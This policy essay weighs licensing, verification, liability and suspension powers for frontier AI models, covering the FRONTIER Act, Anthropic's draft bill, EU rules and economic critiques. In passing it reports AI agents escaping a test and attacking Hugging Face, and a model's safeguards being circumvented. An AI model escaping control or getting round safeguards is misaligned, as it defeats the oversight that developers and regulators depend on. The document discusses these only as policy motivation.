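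The yearly audit checks whether Larkfield followed its own safety framework. A verification organization has the harder task of judging whether the framework, and the way Larkfield carries it out, is good enough. That judgment is useful because companies can weaken rules they write for themselves. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that all three of the top developers have abandoned safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years.

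If Brandt got a license and Larkfield hired it, Brandt would need access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would write a report at least every six months, covering internal use as well as products. The government and Larkfield would receive the report at the same time. Larkfield would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and Brandt would have seven more to say whether the plan was enough. If Brandt later learned that its approval was no longer valid, it would have to report this within seven days.

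Brandt would judge Larkfield by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Brandt's test is surprisingly permissive. If L5's expected benefits were $500 billion, it could pass despite a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $100 billion. The damage might also fall on people who did not benefit.

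Larkfield could release L5 even if it failed the test, because the bill allows companies to release models between reports or after a bad one. Larkfield could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to respond to its findings. It could not be fined just for rejecting a recommended fix, unless its own framework already promised that fix. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed this kind of verification, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

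The largest developers' duty to hire a verifier might also never begin, because it starts at least a year after the government licenses the first organization that has room for a client. If the responsible official licensed nobody, these developers could operate without a verifier and break no rule. Under Jayapal's framework, inaction would instead keep companies from doing business.

### How a verifier gets and keeps its license

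Brandt would apply for a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would follow up on the problems it found, and how its methods would keep pace with new technology. The Under Secretary could issue the license only after finding that Brandt was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

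Brandt would lose the license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. It could also lose the license if technology made its methods obsolete, even if it had done nothing wrong.

Brandt would also lose its license if the models it had verified posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk. It would have a defense if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure occurred because Larkfield ignored that advice. This gives Brandt a reason to report problems it might otherwise overlook. It might also lead Brandt to list every conceivable flaw in case one later mattered, which would make its reports less useful.

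The Under Secretary is effectively approving a way of judging models, which is easier than judging every model. Rival verifiers can also improve their methods without waiting for new regulations. But the government still needs expertise, because an official who can't tell a good test of L5 from a bad one can't tell whether Brandt's plan is adequate.

### When the secretary could step in

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours.

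The secretary would normally have to warn Larkfield and let it try to fix the problem first, but could skip this in an emergency. The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. Larkfield would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing. If each side used all its time, five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

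Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional one only if Larkfield argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. So Larkfield could lose the use of L5 for six weeks before a judge could examine the evidence. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could mean up to ten years in prison. In return, the bill would bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

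The word "imminent" is difficult because the bill defines it only as "present or impending". Suppose Brandt reports that L5 could help someone make a virus, and Larkfield plans to release it in four months. The secretary might have to wait until the release was close, by which time stopping it would be more expensive and controversial. A deployment license would let the government refuse the release without showing that a catastrophe was impending.

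### Two California approaches

An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a weaker version of this design. It would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that got it would have had some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, Ball has proposed a similar arrangement, with private standard-setting bodies that the government licenses but doesn't run.

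Under AB 1405, auditors would enroll with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the agency wouldn't first have to judge whether an auditor's methods were sound.

SB 813 therefore sets stricter checks on the certifier but doesn't require the developer to use one. The FRONTIER Act requires checks on the verifier and makes the largest developers hire one. The Act also has the advantage that a favorable report doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. If a certificate protects Larkfield from lawsuits, the company will look for the certifier that demands the least.

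The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act is aimed at. AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors, and SB 813 might because its certification is voluntary.

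### Good companies can build dangerous models

A company license shows the public that Larkfield is careful in general, which is only modest evidence that L5 is safe. OpenAI had a published safety framework when its agents escaped from a test in July 2026. A model can also change much faster than a company's reputation. The larger of Larkfield's two possible clusters could complete five training runs the size of L5's in the six months between reports.

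All of these proposals try to address this by adding some scrutiny of models. Jayapal would require government testing before a high-risk release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including after a substantial change to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some duties tied to particular models, as long as these are part of a wider set of rules for the company. This seems right, but it brings back part of the difficulty that the company license was supposed to avoid, since someone must again decide which changes to L5 need a separate review.

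Taking away a company's license is also a much harsher penalty than blocking one model. If Larkfield lost its charter, its customers would lose all its products, including harmless ones that hospitals or government offices might rely on. An authority might hesitate to impose that penalty, and Larkfield would know that. Smaller penalties would help, such as a ban on new training runs while existing services continue.

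### New companies below the size triggers

Suppose several Larkfield engineers leave and found a company called Orrin. They raise $900 million and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, Orrin would have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the government about serious incidents. But it wouldn't need a safety framework, yearly audit or verifier, because it would have spent less than $1 billion.

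The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending figures. If Orrin spent $20 billion over three years and sold almost nothing, it would not count as large. It would escape the closest supervision because it kept its models in-house, even though the bill directs verifiers to examine internal use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger handles this better because it depends only on spending, including what a company plans to spend this year. It would cover the $20 billion version of Orrin before its first big training run, if Orrin was honest about its plans. It would miss the $900 million version, but their hybrid trigger would cover both because of the model's compute. Jayapal's framework has no lower limit, so any version of Orrin would need a charter, but so would a two-person start-up, which would clearly hurt competition.

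The FRONTIER Act counts the money of affiliated companies together, which makes it harder for Larkfield to escape the law by using a subsidiary. But its definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary", so Larkfield's lawyers might argue that a directly owned subsidiary doesn't count. Congress could fix that with a few words. A more lasting weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them. As better algorithms let people build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. The secretary couldn't use the suspension power against these models, because it applies only to models above 10^26 operations.

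### Auditors who depend on their clients

Brandt has a reason to be lenient, because Larkfield pays it. Only a few companies would qualify as very large, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. The same arrangement has gone wrong in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and slightly more for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect auditors.

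The FRONTIER Act would require verification organizations to disclose their funding, follow conflict-of-interest rules and have a responsible officer sign each report. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check the findings. Every year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report on how many verifiers there were and how independent they seemed. The bill itself would forbid a large developer from making its yearly auditor's pay depend on the auditor's findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. It leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to regulations.

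It also removes one reason to be careful. If L5 caused a catastrophe, victims could not sue Brandt unless they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But Fathom describes verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", and under this rule almost all of that accountability comes from the threat of losing a license. Even that threat is weaker if there are only two or three verifiers, because revoking one license could leave several developers with nobody to check them.

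Lawfare describes another arrangement, a self-regulatory organization like the one that polices American stockbrokers. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and a member could appeal a decision first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Larkfield couldn't switch to a more lenient organization, because there would be only one. The usual criticism is that the industry would come to control the organization, which would then set weak rules for everyone.

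A better remedy may be to have someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

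The government could do the same for AI by charging the largest developers a fee and assigning their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act instead lets Larkfield choose Brandt. Rechecking Brandt's work would cost more and be less conclusive than rechecking smoke measurements, because judging whether L5 might escape is much harder than measuring smoke. Random assignment would also help less with only two or three verifiers, since each would expect to work for Larkfield again soon.

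## The case against licensing

Some opponents of licensing think AI could be extremely dangerous. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued against licensing in 2023 on the assumption that AI might become the most powerful technology in human history. If it never does, he wrote, a license would be unnecessary, but society could live with it. If it does, he thinks a license would make things much worse, because it would help decide who controls the technology. Other critics object on practical grounds that criminals would ignore the law and officials wouldn't know how to judge the applications.

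### Who gets the full model

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. A regulator who demands a guarantee will therefore let the public have only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the developer keeps the full model. The developer can retrain that model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so its lead grows. People who want money or power then try to get the full model by stealing it, bribing someone, or taking a job at the company or the agency that issues licenses. Howard warns that the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

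In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) worry about a few companies supplying everyone's AI models. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer uses the same model to screen applicants, anyone it rejects may be rejected everywhere. The suppliers would also decide what people can and can't discuss with a chatbot. A government that issues licenses could make that decision for them, as China's does when it tests chatbots for violations of "core socialist values".

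Much of this concentration exists without a license. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies try, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 though no law required it to. But a license could stop developers from publishing the weights of the best models, the remedy Howard prefers. After the American government restricted Anthropic's models that June, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) revived the objection, warning that export controls and limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies without strengthening the weak computer systems that attackers exploit.

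Howard expects openness to be safer because most people aren't criminals, and defenders with the full model would outnumber attackers. That is plausible for software, where one person's patch can protect millions, but less so for a new disease, because one attacker could do enormous damage before any number of defenders could develop a vaccine. Howard's answer is to secure the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller than policing the world's computers.

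One of Howard's arguments is weaker now than when he made it. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Testing a model is a way of using it, so Howard's statement may still be literally true, but the attack shows that rules on the use of AI need to apply before a model has any customers.

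### The falling cost of a given ability

A license restrains only developers who obey the law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a malicious developer can train a model without applying, so the government has to find the developer. It can do this by watching large data centers only as long as training a dangerous model requires one. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller facilities can train equally capable models, so the government has to watch those too and persuade other countries to do the same.

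Narayanan and Kapoor's example was Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. The lowest price Narayanan and Kapoor found for renting such a chip from Amazon was $1.44 an hour, so the run would have cost about $800,000. Thousands of organizations could afford that, though Falcon was well behind GPT-4.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. The length of the delay depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and a criminal group can spend $1 million. If the cost fell by a factor of three each year, the rate Ansari reports for compute, the group could afford the model in a little over four years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite image recognition, where training to a fixed standard became 44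 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that slower rate, the group would wait eight and a half years.

A four-year delay could be very valuable if people use it to fix software or stockpile vaccines. A license would also keep applying to each new generation of models, which would still be expensive. The objection is therefore much stronger against a license meant to keep an ability out of the wrong hands permanently than against one meant to gain time.

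Foreign developers are a separate problem. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that American export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading abroad. But they think the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do.

The objections about enforcement and concentration can both be right if the law affects people unevenly. An unenforceable law wouldn't create a monopoly if everyone ignored it, but a university or a start-up would obey it and perhaps give up, while a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would carry on. The law would then reduce honest competition without removing the danger. This risk is serious if the threshold is low enough to catch universities and start-ups, but small if the only organisations that can afford to cross it are a few large companies that the government can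 easily find.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose restricting who can build powerful models. They distinguish the invention of an AI method from its spread through society, which they observe is slow where safety matters most. They would use that time to make society more resilient, with defenses that work no matter who has the model. Slow adoption is more reassuring about hospitals and power stations, which test new technology carefully, than about attackers, who don't need anyone's approval to start using a model.

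### Applications without agreed standards

Even if every developer applied, an official would need a standard for judging the applications. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by a Stanford-led group of lawyers and computer scientists, compares this with crash tests. Engineers can imitate common road accidents because everyone knows how people use cars. But a general-purpose model isn't built for any particular task, and even Larkfield won't know all of L5's uses when it applies.

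It is hard to impose a duty before there is a standard for meeting it, as New York City found when it required audits for bias in hiring software. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice after many people asked what an audit had to include. The final rule, published that April, specified which statistics to calculate, but people still disagreed about what it required. This is partly because "fair" has several mathematical definitions, and a system often can't satisfy all of them at once.

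The FDA's record is more encouraging. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, 221 of them in 2023. So a regulator can license AI when the product has a narrow job, such as finding tumors in scans. But Guha and colleagues doubt that the same process and timetable would suit a frontier model.

Guha and colleagues also expect a licensing agency to struggle to hire enough experts. At least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI, and a new one might recruit its staff from them, which could leave the officials who oversee medical devices or banks with less help. Guha and colleagues add that licensing is especially prone to capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control the rules. Research on health care, for example, links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licenses.

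Guha and colleagues question whether AI is the right thing to license. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic, and within an hour the chatbots had suggested four viruses. Guha and colleagues found all four on Wikipedia, and suggest that inspecting the laboratories and companies that make dangerous genetic material might prevent more attacks than licensing AI would. Such inspections are a good idea whatever the government does about AI. But the comparison with Wikipedia covers only chatbots from 2023 and public information, so it is weak evidence about what later models can do.

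The lack of standards is a stronger objection to some licenses than to others. Malgieri and Pasquale want applicants to prove that a system is fair, accurate and appropriate, and people will argue indefinitely about what those words mean. The objection is weaker when a license depends on whether L5 can break out of a test environment or help someone make a pathogen. It is hard to find out whether L5 can do these things, but people broadly agree that it would be bad if it could.

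Guha and colleagues would begin with reports of accidents and near misses, so that the government learns about dangers as they appear. They would add outside audits supervised by a public board, with rules to stop developers from influencing their auditors. Two of the group, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped write the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended much the same measures, plus whistleblower protections, and did not propose a license.

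### A registry

People can oppose licensing without wanting weaker rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* that licensing does too little by itself, especially if it covers only the largest models. The alternatives range from collecting information to shutting a model down.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that the government start by finding out who is building what. Larkfield would have to describe L5's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights or the data itself. The office would keep the details confidential, unlike the public database that European lawmakers were considering at the time. Registration would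 apply to models somewhat more capable than GPT-4 and would not, at first, bring any safety requirements.

Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be unlawful. Teller could therefore ask for proof of registration before buying access to L5, so customers would help enforce the law. Hadfield and colleagues expect most honest companies to comply, which would let investigators concentrate on those that don't.

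This is registration, not licensing, as long as the office must accept every complete and honest filing. But the office could remove a developer from the registry for inadequate disclosure. An official who disliked L5 could keep calling the filing inadequate, and registration would then work like a license without the standards or appeals of a good licensing law. Congress could reduce this risk by listing exactly what a filing must contain and making acceptance automatic after a few days.

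Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licenses, which lawmakers could add later where they find a need, such as for models that help run the power grid. In a later version of the proposal, *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues would have developers report a model before public deployment. Under that deadline, Larkfield wouldn't have to report L5 during the months when only its staff use it, so the government might first hear of the model after an escape or a theft.

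### When liability works better

Under liability, a developer can release a harmless model without asking permission. Shavell (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and rules imposed in advance. Two of them, the company's ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit, explain why Larkfield might neglect an expensive safeguard. The other two are who knows more about the risk and how much each system costs to run.

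Imagine two developers that could each buy a safeguard for $10 million. Without it, the first developer's model would cause $30 million of harm on average, and the second's would cause $2 million. The developers know this, but the regulator can't tell the models apart.

- **Liability that always works.** The first developer buys the safeguard to avoid paying $30 million. The second prefers to pay for $2 million of harm. The total cost to society is $12 million.
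- **A rule for everyone.** The regulator makes both developers buy the safeguard, for a total of $20 million. The second developer's safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents.
- **Liability that usually fails.** If victims win compensation only a quarter of the time, the first developer expects to pay $7.5 million and doesn't buy the safeguard. Neither does the second. The total is $32 million of harm.

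Liability works better than rules imposed in advance when victims can identify who harmed them, the company can pay, and the company understands the risk better than the government does. A customer whose records L5 deletes by mistake roughly meets these conditions. Rules imposed in advance are better for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, or one whose victims could never prove which model had helped the attacker. Liability also costs less to run when harms are rare and small, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a licensing office has to examine every applicant.

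Licensing and liability can also work together. Shavell (1983) finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself. A government could therefore require a license that covers only a few catastrophic risks and leave the rest to lawsuits. A license shouldn't protect Larkfield from those lawsuits, or the company would lose its reason to be more careful than the license requires.

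Howard's version of liability would usually punish the person who misuses a model, not the developer, unless the developer was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. That gives Larkfield little reason to buy a safeguard against misuse, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a terrorist. His approach depends much more on protecting laboratories and other sensitive places than on liability.

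Howard also wants developers to describe their data and training, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits first. If an official could refuse a connection after these checks, this would be a license for a particular use of AI. Howard's disagreement with supporters of licensing is about general-purpose models, not every requirement to get permission first.

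### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

A government can also let developers go ahead but keep the power to stop them when there is evidence of danger. Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill of this kind in Congress, which follows a framework the company published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The version of Orrin that spends billions and sells almost nothing would therefore be covered, although it would escape the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

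Larkfield would have to test L5 for serious risks, publish a safety plan and a report on the model, protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about major incidents. Outside evaluators on a Commerce Department register would regularly review the company and its models. Larkfield could pay them, but the payment could not depend on their findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

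The government could block L5 only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* No other agency or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar threshold for harm but would let the secretary issue a temporary order without a judge.

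The list of causes leaves odd gaps. If L5 could help someone make a chemical weapon that would kill thousands, the draft as reported would give the government no power to block it. Losing control of a model wouldn't be enough either. The Hugging Face attack fits one of the listed causes, but the government would also have had to show that the next escape could soon do $1 billion of damage, which would have been difficult because the attack's known effects were far smaller.

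Anthropic is proposing rules for itself, and though it knows a great deal about frontier models, it also has a lot to gain from limiting the government's power over them. An export-control order had cut off its two most capable models from June 12 until the end of that month. Anthropic's draft would make such interruptions harder if courts read the new limits as covering export controls. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But the duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so they wouldn't directly burden small competitors. In a statement carried by Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic defends the proposals as "sensible policies" it has promoted since June. Its interest doesn't make the draft wrong, but Congress should look hardest at the provisions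 that limit the government's power.

### The Senate and European versions

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different arrangement. In September 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described terms that Reuters had obtained from people close to the talks. The government could block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

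Under Anthropic's draft, L5 stays available while the government tries to convince a judge, whereas the Senate terms would let the government block L5 before any judge had heard the case. If the case took a month, the public would bear the risk of the delay under Anthropic's draft, while Larkfield would bear the losses from it under the Senate terms.

The senators would combine the power to block with a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A duty of care can apply long before a model becomes an imminent danger. Its value depends on details the senators haven't published, such as who could sue and what counts as reasonable care. The duty would add little to existing liability if only the government could enforce it, and only after a disaster.

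The European Union already regulates large models without requiring a licence to train or release them. Its AI Act (2024) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Larkfield would usually know before training began, because it plans its computing in advance. After notifying, it could train and release L5 without waiting for approval, but it would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

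Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate L5 itself or through outside experts. It can also tell Larkfield to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if it considers that necessary and appropriate. It doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is near or convince a judge first, though Larkfield could challenge the decision in the Union's courts. If Larkfield defied the Commission, it could face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is more. If Larkfield earned $20 billion a year, the maximum would be $600 million.

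European officials can therefore act on much weaker evidence than Anthropic's draft would require. But their orders apply only to the European market, so Larkfield could keep selling L5 elsewhere.

### The reply from licensing's supporters

Supporters of licensing argue that a power to stop a model on evidence of danger will often be used too late. Suppose L5 tells a customer how to make a virus, and the customer needs eight months to do it. In the first month a judge may not see a near-term risk, and by the eighth the customer already has the instructions and no longer needs L5. An order against the model can keep later customers from getting the same help, but only if Larkfield hasn't published the weights and nobody has stolen them.

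Supporters also reply that licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. Larkfield knows far more about L5 than the Commerce Department does, and under a license it has to produce convincing evidence before it can go ahead. If the government only has a power to suspend, it has to produce the evidence itself, and the company can go ahead when there is doubt. Anthropic's draft narrows the gap in knowledge through outside evaluators, who would examine Larkfield and report to the government, but they may still hesitate to accuse a client of creating an imminent catastrophe.

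The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests leave a 20 percent chance that L5 could help someone kill thousands of people. An authority that requires Larkfield to show that L5 is safe would refuse a license. A judge who had to find the danger more likely than not would leave L5 on sale, though a judge might ask for less under Anthropic's draft, because a risk can be foreseeable without being likely. Opponents of licensing can answer that if five models each had the same 20 percent estimate, the authority would refuse all five, and on average four would be harmless. Whether it should refuse them depends on how much harm the dangerous one would do and how much good the other four would do.

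Supporters of licensing can reply that the lack of expertise weakens the alternatives too. An agency that can't judge a license application can't easily tell when to seek an emergency order either. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing, says that the $15 million budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center is too small for reliable, systematic assessments. It reports that the government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026 after another company found a way around one model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Guha and colleagues see the shortage of experts as a reason not to start licensing, while Third Way sees it as a reason to pay for proper testing before the next emergency. The alternatives would also require the government to hire more experts, but licensing would require many more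 of them from the first day.

One possible compromise is to copy American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials want to block the deal, they have to persuade a judge, and if they do nothing, it can go ahead. Applied to L5, this would give officials time to test the model before anyone outside Larkfield had it, while leaving the burden of proof on the government. It would answer the complaint about timing, but it would answer the one about missing evidence only if the law also made Larkfield hand over its test results and started the 30 days only after it had.

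## Barriers to small firms and gaps that let risky work through

Critics say licensing would crush small developers and also miss dangerous work. Lawmakers can ease either problem by moving the compute threshold, but this makes the other worse. Raising the threshold lets more of the dangerous models go ahead without a license. Lowering it brings in smaller developers, which are least able to afford a license because much of the cost is fixed. Applicants of any size need lawyers, secure servers and people who know how to test a model.

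### One license, three budgets

Suppose a license costs $10 million a year to get and keep. That would be 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget. For a developer with a $100 million budget, it would be 10 percent, which might mean canceling a project. A developer with a $10 million budget would have to spend all of it on the license, so it would have to close, stay below the threshold or break the law.

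Now suppose there are 225 developers of these three sizes, and the richer ones are more likely to build something dangerous. In this invented example, the yearly chance is 20 percent for each of the largest, 2 percent for each of the middle ones and 0.1 percent for each of the smallest.

| Research budget | Developers | Yearly cost of licensing them all | Dangerous models per year, on average | Cost per dangerous model covered |
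|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 | $50 million | 1 | $50 million |
| $100 million | 20 | $200 million | 0.4 | $500 million |
| $10 million | 200 | $2 billion | 0.2 | $10 billion |

If the law covers only the largest developers, the others build three dangerous models every five years without a license. Covering mid-sized developers too reduces that to one. If a dangerous model does $10 billion of damage and licensing prevents half of it, the law saves $5 billion for each dangerous model it covers, so mid-sized developers are worth including and the smallest aren't.

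The answer depends heavily on how closely danger rises with spending. If better training methods gave each middle developer the same 20 percent chance of building a dangerous model, that group would build an average of four a year, and covering each dangerous model would cost only $50 million.

Training costs suggest how small the affected developers could be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that renting chips costs about $70 million for a training run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25. These estimates assume a low rental rate and leave out salaries and failed experiments. A $10 million license would add 14 percent to the larger bill and more than double the smaller one. The paper also cites evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $17.5 million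 a little over four years later, so a fixed threshold would reach poorer developers every year.

### What it costs to apply first

Nobody has studied the effect of an AI licensing law on small developers, so the evidence comes from other industries, most relevantly medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer than companies that followed. She estimated the cost of that delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

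Her data covered American approvals from 1977 to 2007. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) puts the sample at 847 approvals in 249 product categories. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), an earlier version of the research, Stern tested whether the first device waits longer because officials don't understand the technology. She used devices such as implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first defibrillator in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer designs in categories of their own, and the first device in each new category still waited longer, although officials had known the technology for years.

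The first applicants for a new type of device seem to be delayed because nobody has settled what the application should contain. After the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, later applicants were approved 2.8 to 6.6 months faster, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Drugs have had settled procedures for decades, and the first drug in a market faces no such delay. In research that Stern cites, the second drug took about a week longer than the first.

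Small companies were also less likely to be first to enter new markets. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, an earlier conference abstract by Stern, reported that the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among later entrants. That fits the idea that waiting is harder on a company with little money, though small companies may avoid new markets for other reasons.

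An AI licensing office would start with no settled applications, so the delay would probably occur there too. It is less clear who would bear it. If the threshold is high, the largest developers would have to apply first, and Larkfield would pay to work out what a good application looks like. Small developers such as Orrin could then copy it, unless Larkfield's early applications led officials to expect evidence that only a company of its size can produce.

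Removing approval requirements can also help small companies. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared established types of medical device that the FDA moved to lighter rules with types whose rules it didn't change. Under the lighter rules, innovation increased and more new companies entered the market. The gains in innovation were largest among smaller companies with less experience of regulation. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and deaths. However, the FDA had chosen devices with a long record of use, so his results support dropping a license once officials understand a kind of model, but don't reliably predict what would happen if new kinds of model didn't need one.

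### Licensed workers and European websites

Economists have studied occupational licenses, such as those for barbers and electricians, more than any other kind. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of a state border where only one state licensed an occupation. Licensing reduced the number of people doing the job by 17 to 27 percent on average. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, weighed the losses against the benefits of better-trained workers and estimated that licensing on balance destroys about 12 percent of the value workers and customers get from the occupation.

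These percentages shouldn't be applied to frontier AI. A license that requires a year of training is often the main obstacle to becoming a barber, whereas the main obstacle to building a frontier model is the price of the chips. A bad haircut also harms only one customer, so the studies contain nothing like the rare disaster that an AI license is supposed to prevent. The comparison is much better for a license that covers every company with an AI product, as Jayapal's charter might, because many of those companies are small and cheap to start.

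The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, imposed fixed compliance costs on businesses of all sizes, though it is not a license either. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these companies fell by 15 percent for European visitors. Websites mostly kept the biggest companies, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising companies, which regulators watched most closely.

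The harm to mobile apps was greater. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and found that the number of new ones fell by half.

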